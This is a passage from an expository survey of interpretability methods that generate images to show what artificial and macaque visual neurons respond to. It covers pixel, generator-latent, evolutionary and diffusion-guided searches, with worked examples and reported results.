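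In a three-part study, 58 volunteers rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images for inner neurons matched photographs that strongly activate them, and described class images in their own words. VITAL came first in all three parts. The second part favours VITAL, which is designed to imitate strongly activating photographs. The third is the fairest because participants had no hint of the answer. A text model measured how close each description was to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion.

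Another 42 people did a covered-photograph task like the one in the MACO study. For nine inner neurons, they chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier. These percentages fit 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so the differences are small. Görgün and colleagues also don't report results for a comparison group without prototypes. In Fel and colleagues' pilot of an easier version of the task, people without prototypes were right 83% of the time.

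#### Dependence on a dataset

VITAL's improvement makes it dependent on a dataset. MACO uses a single average spectrum from photographs, but VITAL needs reference images chosen for each neuron. It is therefore limited, as a dataset search is, by patterns missing from the dataset and backgrounds shared by the chosen images. The relevance weights help with shared backgrounds, but only to the extent that they estimate relevance accurately.

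For a class neuron, the references are chosen by label and the loss doesn't include the neuron's own activation, so the image shows how the network represents photographs with that label. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the 50 references, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still recognised 99.9% of the resulting images.

### What hand-written rules leave out

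Even VITAL handles composition poorly. Its images of ambulances and vacuum cleaners are hard to interpret, and those of scorpions and water snakes from ViT-L-32 don't clearly show the animal. Sorting probably contributes, because it discards the position of each activation. A channel that responds to wheels has the same sorted values whether the wheels are under the ambulance or on its roof, so the difference can show up only in other channels.

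More generally, a rule can rank images without describing what real ones are like. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* groups the Fourier method, MACO and VITAL as searches for a single extreme image, which may be atypical of natural images. Suppose every pixel of a noise image varies independently around mid-grey, with values near grey the most likely. The single most probable image is uniformly grey, but a random draw almost never looks like that. Similarly, an image can satisfy a rule about smoothness or frequency better than any photograph and still not look like one.

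Researchers began to replace such rules with generators in 2016. A generator trained on photographs has learned much that is hard to write as a rule, such as where an animal's legs go. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both chose not to use one, because a convincing leg in the image might then come from the generator's training rather than from what activates the neuron.

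## Optimising the latent code of a generator network

A search with a generator runs through two networks, from the latent code z to the image G(z) to the activation:

z → G(z) → a(G(z))

Both networks keep their weights fixed, so only the code changes.

### How the gradient reaches the code

Gradient ascent on pixels needs only g, the list of slopes that gives each pixel's effect on the activation. To improve the code, the computer also needs to know how each number in the code affects each pixel. These effects form the generator's Jacobian J, a table with one row per pixel value and one column per code number. The gradient for the code combines the two:

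∂a/∂z = Jᵀg

For each code number, this formula multiplies the number's effect on every pixel by that pixel's effect on the activation, then adds the products. If a generator turns 4,096 numbers into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, J has about 805 million entries. The computer never has to compute J itself, because working backwards through the generator, as it already does through the classifier, gives Jᵀg directly.

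If an image has two pixels and the generator's code is a single number z that sets both, then G(z) = (z, z). If g = (3, −1), brightening the left pixel raises the activation and brightening the right one lowers it. A search over pixels would therefore brighten the left and darken the right, but the generator can only change both by the same amount. Its J is a column of two ones, so Jᵀg = 3 − 1 = 2. With a step size of 1, z rises by 2 and both pixels brighten by 2.

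The pixel gradient (3, −1) is the sum of a change in brightness, (1, 1), and a change in contrast, (2, −2). The generator keeps only the brightness change, so for the same amount of change in the image, the activation rises 45% as fast as it would if each pixel could change freely.

Discarding fine contrast keeps noise out of the image, but the neuron may detect that contrast. If g were (3, −3), Jᵀg would be zero and the search would stop immediately, however strongly the neuron responds to contrast. A latent search stops when no small change to the latent code would increase the activation, even though other images may activate the neuron far more.

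Real generators make some patterns hard to produce, but not impossible. Suppose the code has a second number that brightens the left pixel by 0.1 and darkens the right one by 0.1. The same step now changes the image by (2.04, 1.96). Some contrast appears, but relative to brightness it grows 100 times more slowly than it would with free pixels. The weights in the Fourier method have a similar effect, except that researchers choose those weights and a generator learns its own from photographs. A real generator's Jacobian also changes with the code, so the computer recalculates the gradient at every step.

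### A generator that runs a classifier backwards

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) called their version of this method deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM) in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They used a generator that two of them had already trained to rebuild a photograph from the output of one layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of the early eight-layer image classifier AlexNet. That layer, the sixth, is called fc6 and summarises an image in 4,096 numbers. The generator learned to make the rebuilt image match the original in both its pixels and its features inside CaffeNet. It also learned to fool a discriminator, a network that was learning to tell generated images from photographs.

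The results depend heavily on which layer supplies the code. The best prototypes came from fc6, where each number draws on the whole image. Codes from convolutional layers allow more accurate reconstructions of photographs, but searching them produced images of the same fragments repeated. The researchers suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code controls only a small region, so the search has to adjust every region separately and nothing determines whether the whole picture contains one robin or four. Convolutional codes also contain many more numbers, which may make them harder to optimise.

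The generator learned only from the codes of real photographs, so the search has to stay near such codes. Nguyen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation images through CaffeNet to find the usual range of each number, and kept the search within it:

maximise a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, with every zᵢ between 0 and 3σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th number, and λ = 0.005 sets a small penalty on the overall size of the code. The lower limit is zero because fc6 ends in a ReLU. These limits improved the images substantially, but they apply to each number separately, so all 4,096 numbers can be within their limits even when no photograph would produce that combination.

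The researchers chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. The settings therefore reflect human taste as well as what activates the neuron. The researchers also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognisable it was, so a clear picture is not evidence of a high activation.

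#### Other networks and other photographs

The same generator worked well for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, a dataset of 2.5 million photographs in 205 scene categories. It produced images of ballrooms and other scenes even though it was trained on ImageNet, where most photographs centre on an object. The images were less sharp for a network that classifies video frames into 101 human actions. That network differs from CaffeNet in its structure and training images, and either difference could be the cause.

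Changing only the target network's architecture also reduced quality. GoogLeNet and the 50-layer ResNet were trained on ImageNet, as CaffeNet was, but their prototypes looked worse than CaffeNet's. ResNet differs most from CaffeNet, and its prototypes looked worst. The generator may work better with networks that resemble the one it inverts, or the gradient may deteriorate as it passes through more layers. Comparing two networks by the look of their prototypes is therefore risky, because the blurrier set may come from a network that suits the generator less well.

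For neurons inside CaffeNet, the method gave more realistic colours and textures than an earlier one based on total variation and averages of real images, and the two methods' images often showed the same feature for a given neuron. But the generator rendered human and animal faces badly, so a poor face in a prototype is weak evidence of whether the neuron detects faces.

### Separating the neuron from the generator

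To find out how much of a prototype comes from the generator's training, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters for the first network, swapping their colour channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. They then used the original generator to make prototypes for both groups of class neurons in each network.

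The prototypes for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often showed whole objects with natural colours. Since the generator was the same, the differences must come from the neurons. This is good evidence that the generator can depart from the photographs it learned from when doing so activates a neuron more strongly. The generator might still add features of its own, though, and because the changes tested were large and affected whole images, the prototypes might still fail to show a subtler preference.

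Another experiment examined prototypes that lack structure, such as patches of fur for a dog class. The researchers took five classes with this problem, moved the photographs showing the whole object in a standard pose into new classes, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. Prototypes for the new classes showed an entire school bus with wheels and windows, and an Irish terrier standing on its feet. The generator could evidently produce whole objects, so the incoherent prototypes probably reflect the variety of the training photographs. Standard views made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 4% of the Irish terriers, compared with 31% of table lamps and 49% of bramblings, whose prototypes were usually coherent. But the percentage was almost the same for cups (18%), whose prototypes were incoherent, as for joysticks (19%), whose prototypes were coherent, so it can't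 be the whole explanation.

A prototype can also suggest an experiment that doesn't depend on the generator. When the researchers optimised whole videos for an action-recognition network, the frames didn't follow smoothly from one another. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's decisions hardly changed, which confirmed that it was ignoring frame order.

### Sampling a range of images

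DGN-AM usually produces nearly the same picture from different starting codes. For the class neuron for cardoons, a thistle-like plant, it draws a close-up of one or a few flowers against a green background. This closely matches the nine training photographs that activate the neuron most, but cardoon photographs in general are much more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug &amp; Play Generative Networks*, set out to recover that variety. Their method, PPGN, samples codes that are both plausible and activating, where DGN-AM climbs to a single peak. At each step, it updates the code as follows:

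z ← z + ε₁(R(z) − z) + ε₂ · ∂ log P(G(z))/∂z + noise

P is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class, so the middle term is the latent gradient from before, applied to a log probability. R is a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise added to a code. If z is an unusual code, R(z) lies closer to the codes of real photographs, and R(z) − z points towards them. DGN-AM corrects the code more crudely, with a penalty that shrinks it slightly towards zero at every step, as if plausible codes formed a single cluster there.

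Training a separate seven-layer network as R barely improved on DGN-AM. Using the generator itself worked better. The generator turns the code into an image, AlexNet processes the image, and the resulting fc6 activations are R(z). If part of the code has no realistic counterpart in the image, AlexNet can't recover it, and the correction towards R(z) gradually removes it. The best version used almost no random noise (ε = 10⁻¹⁷) yet moved between different images much faster than DGN-AM, so the variety seems to come mainly from the correction. A large ε₁, which makes the correction stronger, pulls every image towards a generic photograph.

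Nguyen and colleagues also applied PPGN to neuron 196 in AlexNet's fifth layer, which earlier work had identified as a face detector. PPGN produced human faces and dog faces, but also images that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single prototype would not have shown most of this range. However, because PPGN balances activation against plausibility, its samples do not reliably show how strongly an image can activate the neuron.

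### Searching without gradients

Researchers can't compute a gradient through a living neuron, but they can still search the latent space by trial and error. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in macaques with the fc6 generator and a genetic algorithm.

Each experiment began with 40 codes for random grey textures. The generator turned them into images, which appeared on a screen for 100 milliseconds each while the monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point. Each image's score was the number of spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the background rate. The algorithm kept the ten best codes unchanged and made 30 new ones by combining and randomly altering codes from the previous generation, favouring those with high scores. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 image presentations,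 over one to three hours.

For example, if codes had only four numbers, (1, 4, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 5, 2) could combine into (1, 0, 5, 2), and a random alteration might turn this into (1, 0, 5, 2.3). If the image generated from this code activates the neuron more than most, the code is kept and used to make later ones. The generator is essential because a random change to the pixels mostly adds specks, while a random change to the code alters shapes, colours and textures, which are more likely to affect a neuron deep in the visual system.

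*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested the procedure on artificial neurons, without access to gradients and with a limit of 10,000 images per run. For CaffeNet's goldfish neuron, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the evolved image gave 72.42. Across six network architectures, evolved images beat the best of 10,000 random photographs in every layer tested except early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the evolved images had no reliable advantage.

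They also compared the genetic algorithm with two alternatives. One estimates slopes by changing the code slightly and comparing the responses. The other, natural evolution strategies, samples codes around a centre and moves the centre towards those that score well. Both did better than the genetic algorithm in deep layers when the responses had no noise. Real neurons respond differently each time they receive the same image, so the researchers added random variation to imitate that of spike counts. With this noise, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as the alternatives in all five layers tested, and estimating slopes often failed, probably because noise hides the effect of a small change.

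Starting from different random codes usually changed the final activation by less than 10%, though the images differed in their details. In CaffeNet's deeper layers, a code halfway between two evolved codes usually gave a weaker response than either. The two evolved codes may lie on separate peaks of activation, or on a single curved ridge that the midpoint falls outside.

### What neurons in the monkey brain selected

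Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that responds to objects and their parts. Each electrode recorded either a single neuron or several at once. Responses to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of reference images shown throughout the experiments stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable.

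The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 experiments, and significantly lower in one. The experiments used far fewer natural images than ImageNet contains, so they don't show that evolved images would evoke stronger responses than the best of a million photographs. At one site in the face-preferring cortex of a monkey called Ge, the most effective natural images showed a person who cared for the animals every day, wearing a protective mask and gown. The evolved image somewhat resembled this person, but the response to it was about four spikes per second lower.

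Three searches on different days used the responses of the same single neuron. Each ended with a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. The researchers also recorded this neuron's responses to 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that excited it most showed a monkey's head and torso. The evolved images fit this preference but are not recognisable as monkeys, so they are better evidence of the colours and shapes that excite the neuron than of the category it prefers.

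### One neuron, two generators

The fc6 generator tends to produce textures and loose shapes when a living neuron's responses guide the search. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, asked how much the results depend on this tendency. They used the responses at each recording site to guide two searches at once, one with the fc6 generator and one with BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. Half of the 256 numbers in BigGAN's code determine the kind of object, and the other half determine details such as its size and angle.

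BigGAN's images resemble ImageNet photographs much more closely than the fc6 generator's do. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, BigGAN scores 10 and the fc6 generator scores 197. But the fc6 generator is much better at reproducing an arbitrary photograph, because BigGAN tends to produce an object whatever the target is.

The researchers analysed 154 paired searches in two monkeys, from 87 electrode sites. Most signals came from several neurons near the electrode, so the results describe small groups of cells more than individual ones. The images from both generators alternated within each session, and the same algorithm optimised both codes, with a step size suited to each generator. A search succeeded if the firing rate rose significantly (p < 0.01) above its level at the start. These are the numbers of successful searches in V1, V4 and posterior IT, from the earliest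 visual area to the latest:

| Area | Paired searches | fc6 generator (textures) | BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses in all three areas, which left less room for improvement and could have lowered its success rate. But the final responses showed the same pattern. Wang and Ponce expressed each response as a fraction of the highest average in its session. Where both searches succeeded, V4 sites ended at 0.90 with textures and 0.78 with objects, while posterior IT sites ended at 0.82 with both. Posterior IT sites also reached most of their gain sooner with BigGAN, after about 18 generations instead of 22.

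In posterior IT, texture and object images produced equal average responses, but the timing differed. Texture images produced stronger responses between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and object images from 110 milliseconds onwards. The algorithm scored each image by the average firing rate it evoked from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it treated the two patterns as equivalent. The prototype depends on this choice of score, much as an artificial neuron's prototype depends on how researchers reduce its map to one number.

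For artificial neurons, by contrast, the fc6 generator reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer the researchers tested, including the final object-classification layer. It did so even though BigGAN's images are more realistic. The researchers connect this with the known tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture. The fc6 generator may also have an advantage because it learned to invert the features of a similar classifier.

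#### Checking whether the search reached a peak

A successful search could still stop before reaching the strongest image available. In 2022, Wang and Ponce mapped responses around optimised images from the fc6 generator and found smooth, bell-shaped peaks. In the new study they did the same with BigGAN in four monkeys, moving away from the final code in up to 20 directions and measuring the response along each.

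When the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve, and 12% gave a steady slope. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A steady slope means that an image further along would have raised firing more, so the search had stopped too early. A bell-shaped curve suggests a peak, but only along that direction and among the images that BigGAN can generate.

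### How the generator shapes the prototype

Optimising images for one site in posterior IT led the fc6 generator to a brown curved surface and BigGAN to a bird-like creature on grass. Both images produced similar firing rates, and both contain a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in one and appears almost alone in the other. The site is therefore more likely to be responding to the curve than to birds. A researcher who had used only BigGAN might reasonably have concluded that the site detects birds.

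Wang and Ponce argue that this is typical, and that neurons respond to local features which each generator places in a different setting. Their measurements support the argument only weakly. The two images from one site had an average network-feature similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for images from different sites. The difference is statistically reliable because there were many comparisons, but it is only about a fifth of the standard deviation. Some sites may respond to several unrelated things, with each generator finding a different one.

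A generator can distort a prototype by adding what usually accompanies a feature or by failing to draw the feature at all. BigGAN adds a body to a curved edge because its training photographs show whole objects. It probably failed in all ten V1 searches because V1 neurons respond to small edges and patterns, which it can't easily draw without an object. A similar limit may explain why PPGN did badly on people and giraffes when Nguyen and colleagues used it to draw images from captions, since neither is a category in the generator's training set.

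The fc6 generator imposes less structure because of how it was trained. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) contrasts it with conventional generators, which are trained to produce convincing images from codes drawn at random across the whole latent space. The fc6 generator was trained on the codes of particular photographs, so other codes can produce images that resemble no object. It can therefore produce features that have no name, but limits on the code matter more.

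Wang and Ponce recommend using more than one generator because every generator has some bias, and they suggest adding diffusion models. A feature that two generators both produce is more likely to reflect what the neuron responds to. But both of their generators were trained on ImageNet, so a shared feature could just be common in those photographs. Xiao and Kreiman tested a version of the fc6 generator trained on photographs of places, and it reached activations similar to the original's in both CaffeNet and a network trained on scenes. They compared only activation strength, though, and images that activate a neuron equally can look as different as a bird and a curved surface.

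## Optimising or guiding a diffusion model

Wang and Ponce suggested adding diffusion models to the generators that researchers use to find prototypes. These models can produce a much wider range of realistic images than BigGAN or the fc6 generator. They build each image over many denoising steps, so researchers can apply the neuron's gradient at more than one point. They can treat the whole chain of steps as one generator and adjust its inputs, rerunning the chain after each change. Alternatively, they can run the chain once and push the unfinished image towards a higher activation at every step.

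### Adjusting the inputs of the whole chain

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) searched the inputs of Stable Diffusion. Many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at each step, so the same inputs give a different image each time. DiG-IN uses a sampler called DDIM, which adds none, so the inputs determine the final image. The computer can then work backwards from the neuron's activation to the inputs, as it does with any other generator.

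The search changes the starting noise, the vectors that represent the prompt, and the vectors that represent an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters because Stable Diffusion estimates the noise twice at every step, with the prompt C and with the empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(C) + w · (ε(C) − ε(∅))

If the two estimates for one value are 0.5 and 0.4, a weight w of 3 gives 0.8. Changing the vectors for the empty prompt therefore also changes the image. DiG-IN gives every denoising step its own copy of both sets of vectors, so a chain of 20 steps has 41 separate inputs, including the starting noise.

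In Stable Diffusion 1.4, those inputs contain about 2.4 million numbers, three times as many as the 786,432 pixel values in the 512-by-512 output image. The fc6 generator restricts a search partly by having a code of only 4,096 numbers. DiG-IN's images are instead kept natural by the denoising network, which every change has to pass through. Augustin and colleagues found that this strongly favours meaningful changes over adversarial ones. As a further safeguard, they averaged the gradient over random crops of the image with a little noise added. In their example of a finch, the gradient without this averaging was noisy and not concentrated on the bird.

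The main drawback is that optimisation takes a lot of computation and memory. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and the intermediate results of a whole chain don't fit in a graphics card's memory. DiG-IN therefore uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the results and recomputes the others when they are needed. This gives the exact gradient but repeats much of the computation. To edit one photograph, DiG-IN runs 20 rounds of optimisation with 20 denoising steps each, or 400 steps in total, not counting the recomputation and the backward passes. Generating an image without optimisation would take 20 steps. Augustin and colleagues suggest using faster diffusion models that need only one to eight steps.

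### What DiG-IN's neuron images showed

A DiG-IN search for a neuron begins with a dataset search. CogAgent, a model that can describe images, lists the objects in the five training images that activate the neuron most. For each object, Stable Diffusion then makes eight images from the prompt "a photograph of a …", and the starting prompt names the object whose images activate the neuron most on average. The search therefore starts near something relevant, but its result may depend on which objects CogAgent listed from five images. Augustin and colleagues aimed to show one concept per neuron rather than everything that activates it.

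They studied neurons just before the final classification layer of an ImageNet classifier, SE-ResNet-D 152. Four of these neurons responded to some kind of water. Each neuron's average activation was between 12.66 and 18.21 on images made for it, but at most 2.67 on images made for any of the other three. A label such as "water" would have hidden these differences. Other groups showed similar distinctions. One neuron responded to piles of reddish sand and another to larger chunks, and several leaf neurons responded to leaves of different colours and in different conditions.

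The starting prompt alone was much less effective. For two of the water neurons, the best prompt was "water", and the four example images it produced had activations between 0.02 and 2.12. After optimisation, the activations were between 10.66 and 17.61. The corresponding training photographs reached 5.31 to 7.95.

For all 16 neurons in a larger display, the average activation of the generated images was higher than the training-set maximum. The activation ratio ranged from 1.03 to 2.09, with a median of 1.65. These neurons were selected to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it would succeed on randomly chosen neurons.

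#### Editing a real photograph

DiG-IN can also start from a photograph. It first finds inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph, then raises or lowers a neuron's activation while penalising changes to the main object. Augustin and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 neuron that earlier researchers had labelled a spurious cue for the class "fiddler crab". Raising the activation made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. In one photograph, the activation fell from 2.24 to 0.02, and the classifier's probability for "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. The crab hardly changed, so this is stronger evidence of a spurious cue than a new image of sand would be.

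An earlier method that optimises pixels raised the same neuron's activation to 9.76, compared with 5.74 for DiG-IN. But its image showed mostly artificial patterns, and the probability of "fiddler crab" fell to zero. DiG-IN's activation is probably lower partly because it keeps the image realistic, and the penalty that preserves the crab may also contribute.

For eight neurons, Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of the activation in edited images came from outside the main object. The share was 77% to 86% for the four neurons labelled as responding to backgrounds and 31% to 50% for the four labelled as responding to objects. The labels therefore seem broadly right, but the penalty raises the share for both groups because it forces the search to work mainly on the background.

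Some errors come from Stable Diffusion. Images for one neuron had the badly formed hands and feet that the model often generates. The search may also fail to find a concept that the model has never learned.

### Guiding each denoising step

Guidance avoids running the chain repeatedly. However, the image is noisy for most of the chain, and the network under study was trained on clean photographs, so its response to a half-finished image may be meaningless. Guidance therefore first estimates what the finished image would look like.

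A noisy image x at step t is a mixture of a clean image and noise, in proportions that the diffusion model's designers set in advance. If the model estimates the noise as ε, the computer can subtract it and rescale what is left:

x̂₀ = (x − √(1 − ᾱ) · ε) / √ᾱ

Here ᾱ falls from nearly 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. If ᾱ is 0.25, a pixel value is 0.9 and the estimated noise is 0.6, the clean value is (0.9 − 0.866 × 0.6) / 0.5, or about 0.76. The network under study processes this estimate, and the computer works out how changing the noisy image would raise the activation. The sampler then removes a slightly different noise:

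ε′ = ε − λ · g

The vector g points in the direction that raises the activation fastest, and λ sets the guidance strength. Each step removes noise as usual but also moves the image slightly along g.

Guidance passes the gradient back through only one denoising step at a time, so it needs far less memory than DiG-IN. It is also less exact, because it calculates how a change affects the current estimate of the image rather than the finished image, as DiG-IN does. Early in the chain that estimate is usually blurred, and later steps can alter whatever the guidance added.

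#### EGG and models of the monkey brain

*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) used this method, called EGG, to find preferred images for neurons in macaque area V4. The gradient came from networks that predict the responses of 1,244 recorded neurons. The "Gaussian" model takes its features from an image classifier and predicts each neuron's response from the features at a fixed position. The "Attention" model learned its features from the recordings, and the position it uses can change with the image.

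The researchers compared EGG with gradient ascent on pixels for 90 neurons that both models predicted reasonably well. Gradient ascent took 1,000 steps and blurred the gradient to suppress noise. EGG took 50 or 100 denoising steps with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The researchers ran each method three times per neuron and fixed the overall size of the pixel values so that neither method could raise the activation just by increasing contrast.

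An adversarial maximum often depends on the quirks of one network, so a different network can help to expose it. The researchers generated each image with one group of five networks and measured its activation with another group, which had either the same design or the other one. These are the average activations:

| Images made with | Activation measured with | Gradient ascent | EGG |
|---|---|---|---|
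| Gaussian | Other Gaussian networks | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention networks | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Other Attention networks | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian networks | 4.42 | 5.50 |

EGG did better in every row, though the difference in the first could be due to chance. When the images were tested on a network with a different design, its advantage was 19% for images made with the Gaussian model and 24% for those made with the Attention model. Restricting the search to more natural images can therefore increase activation in another network, even though it excludes some of the images that would activate the original network most.

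Attention networks still responded much more strongly to images made with other Attention networks (10.56) than to images made with Gaussian networks (6.53). The two models are supposed to describe the same neurons, so much of what makes an image effective still depends on the model. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect EGG's images to activate real neurons at least as well as those from gradient ascent, but these comparisons tested the images only on models.

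EGG took an average of 46 seconds per image, compared with 219 for gradient ascent. The speed matters when researchers record from a neuron, generate images for it and show them to the same animal, because the recordings may not stay stable for long. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues estimate that EGG would have cut the computing time of a previous V4 study from about 1.25 years on one graphics card to 0.25 years.

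Other researchers have guided diffusion models with networks that predict human brain scans. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used one such method, BrainDiVE, to generate 200 images for each group of brain regions and displayed the five with the highest predicted activation. The categories of these images matched what earlier research had found about those regions. But the same network guided the image generation and selected the five images, so the match is stronger evidence about the network than about the brain. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023), which introduced BrainDiVE, acknowledges that new brain scans are needed to confirm that its images produce the strongest responses.

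### What distribution should guidance aim for?

A guided diffusion model can produce many different images for one neuron. This raises a question that doesn't arise with a single optimum, namely how often each kind of image should appear. Zhou, Luo and colleagues propose an answer in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images. They look for a new distribution q(x) whose average activation is at least some target m, and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

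KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

One way to solve this is to give activation a price β and minimise KL(q‖p) − β · Σ q(x)a(x). If the probability of one image rises slightly, this quantity changes at the rate log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βa(x). At the minimum, the rate must be the same for every image, because otherwise shifting a little probability from an image with a higher rate to one with a lower rate would improve the result. So log(q(x)/p(x)) equals βa(x) plus a constant, which gives:

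q(x) = p(x) · e^(βa(x)) / Z

This exponentially tilted distribution multiplies each image's natural probability by a factor that grows with its activation, then divides by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. A higher target m requires a larger β.

Suppose there are only three types of image. Most photographs (90%) don't activate the neuron at all, 9% give an activation of 1, and 1% give an activation of 4. With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 54.6. The weighted values are 0.90, 0.245 and 0.546, which add up to 1.69, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.53, 0.14 and 0.32. Other values of β give very different mixtures:

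| β | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 4 | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.82 |

At β = 1, the rarest type has become 32 times more common, but more than half of the images still don't activate the neuron. The target applies only to the average, so a few strong images can make up for many irrelevant ones. A researcher who looked at only four samples could easily misjudge what the neuron detects. At β = 2, nearly all the samples activate the neuron strongly, but the type with an activation of 1 has almost disappeared.

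### Why not keep only the strongest images?

A simpler rule is to keep only images whose activation is above a threshold, much as a dataset search keeps the top 20. In the three-type example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves the two types that activate the neuron, in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1. Their average activation is 1.3, slightly below the tilted distribution's 1.44, but the KL divergence from natural images is higher, at 2.30 instead of 0.91. Raising the threshold above 1 leaves only the rarest type and raises the average to 4.

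Zhou and colleagues identify three problems with thresholds. One is that most of the images kept may be only just above the threshold. If activations have the exponential tail described in the discussion of dataset size, with a scale of 1, 63% of the images above any threshold lie within one unit of it. Tilting the distribution with β = 0.5 lowers this to 39%. The images kept may therefore reflect the choice of threshold more than the neuron's strongest responses.

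Thresholds are also unstable. If a threshold rises from 7.0 to 7.1, images in between become impossible, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions becomes infinite. This overstates the change, because the divergence would be infinite even if only one image in a million dropped out.

The remaining problem with a threshold is that, for the same average activation, it never stays closer to natural images than tilting does, because the tilted distribution is by definition the closest one with that average. Tilting's closeness, measured by KL divergence, is an advantage only if it makes images easier to understand, and Zhou and colleagues themselves point out that realism and interpretability are different.

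They compared the two rules in a toy world where an "image" is a point on a plane, natural images form several clusters, and the activation depends on the point's angle. They set both rules to give the same average activation. In the table, "near threshold" is the share of points above the threshold that lie within 0.05 of it. The last two columns show the distance from the natural distribution and the change when the target rises by 0.08. Both are measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of points.

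| Average activation | Rule | Near threshold | Distance from natural | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Threshold | 0.0103 | 0.203 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilting | 0.0101 | 0.150 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Threshold | 0.0140 | 0.418 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilting | 0.0104 | 0.314 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Threshold | 0.0186 | 0.620 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Tilting | 0.0083 | 0.510 | 0.0187 |

Tilting did better on every measure, but at an average activation of 5 the two rules put almost the same number of points near the threshold. The level of activation also mattered more than the choice of rule. Tilting to an average of 7 moved the distribution further from natural images than using a threshold to reach 6.

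Researchers could also apply tilting without a diffusion model, by weighting the photographs in a dataset by e^(βa) and drawing from them at random. With β = 2, a photograph with an activation of 14 would appear about 55 times as often as one with an activation of 12. As β grows, a few photographs would soon dominate, and eventually almost every draw would be the one with the highest activation. A diffusion model can keep producing new images at high activations, where a dataset has only a handful.

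### Testing the idea on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, guides a diffusion model towards the tilted distribution. Like EGG, it estimates the clean image at every step and uses the gradient of the activation. It takes an ordinary denoising step to reach x′ and then adds a correction:

x ← x′ + ζβ · ∇a(x̂₀)

Here ζ is a step size that can vary along the chain. EGG rescales its gradient to a length of 1, so its guidance is equally strong whether the activation is changing quickly or slowly. The EnergyDPS formula keeps the gradient's size, so the strength of its guidance depends on β.

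Zhou and colleagues prove that EnergyDPS samples from the tilted distribution under certain conditions, but in general using a single clean estimate is an approximation. A noisy image could turn into many different clean ones, and exact guidance would average e^(βa) over all of them. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture with an activation of 0 or one with an activation of 4. With β = 1, the average of e^0 = 1 and e^4 ≈ 54.6 is 27.8, so exact guidance would treat the noisy image as very promising. But the clean estimate might be a blur of the two pictures that barely activates the neuron.

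The researchers tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision encoder. They used features from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, in place of individual neurons. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which optimises the phases of an image's Fourier components, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt vector. They argue that DiffExplainer can't express features that are hard to put into words. They adjusted all three methods to reach roughly the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most.

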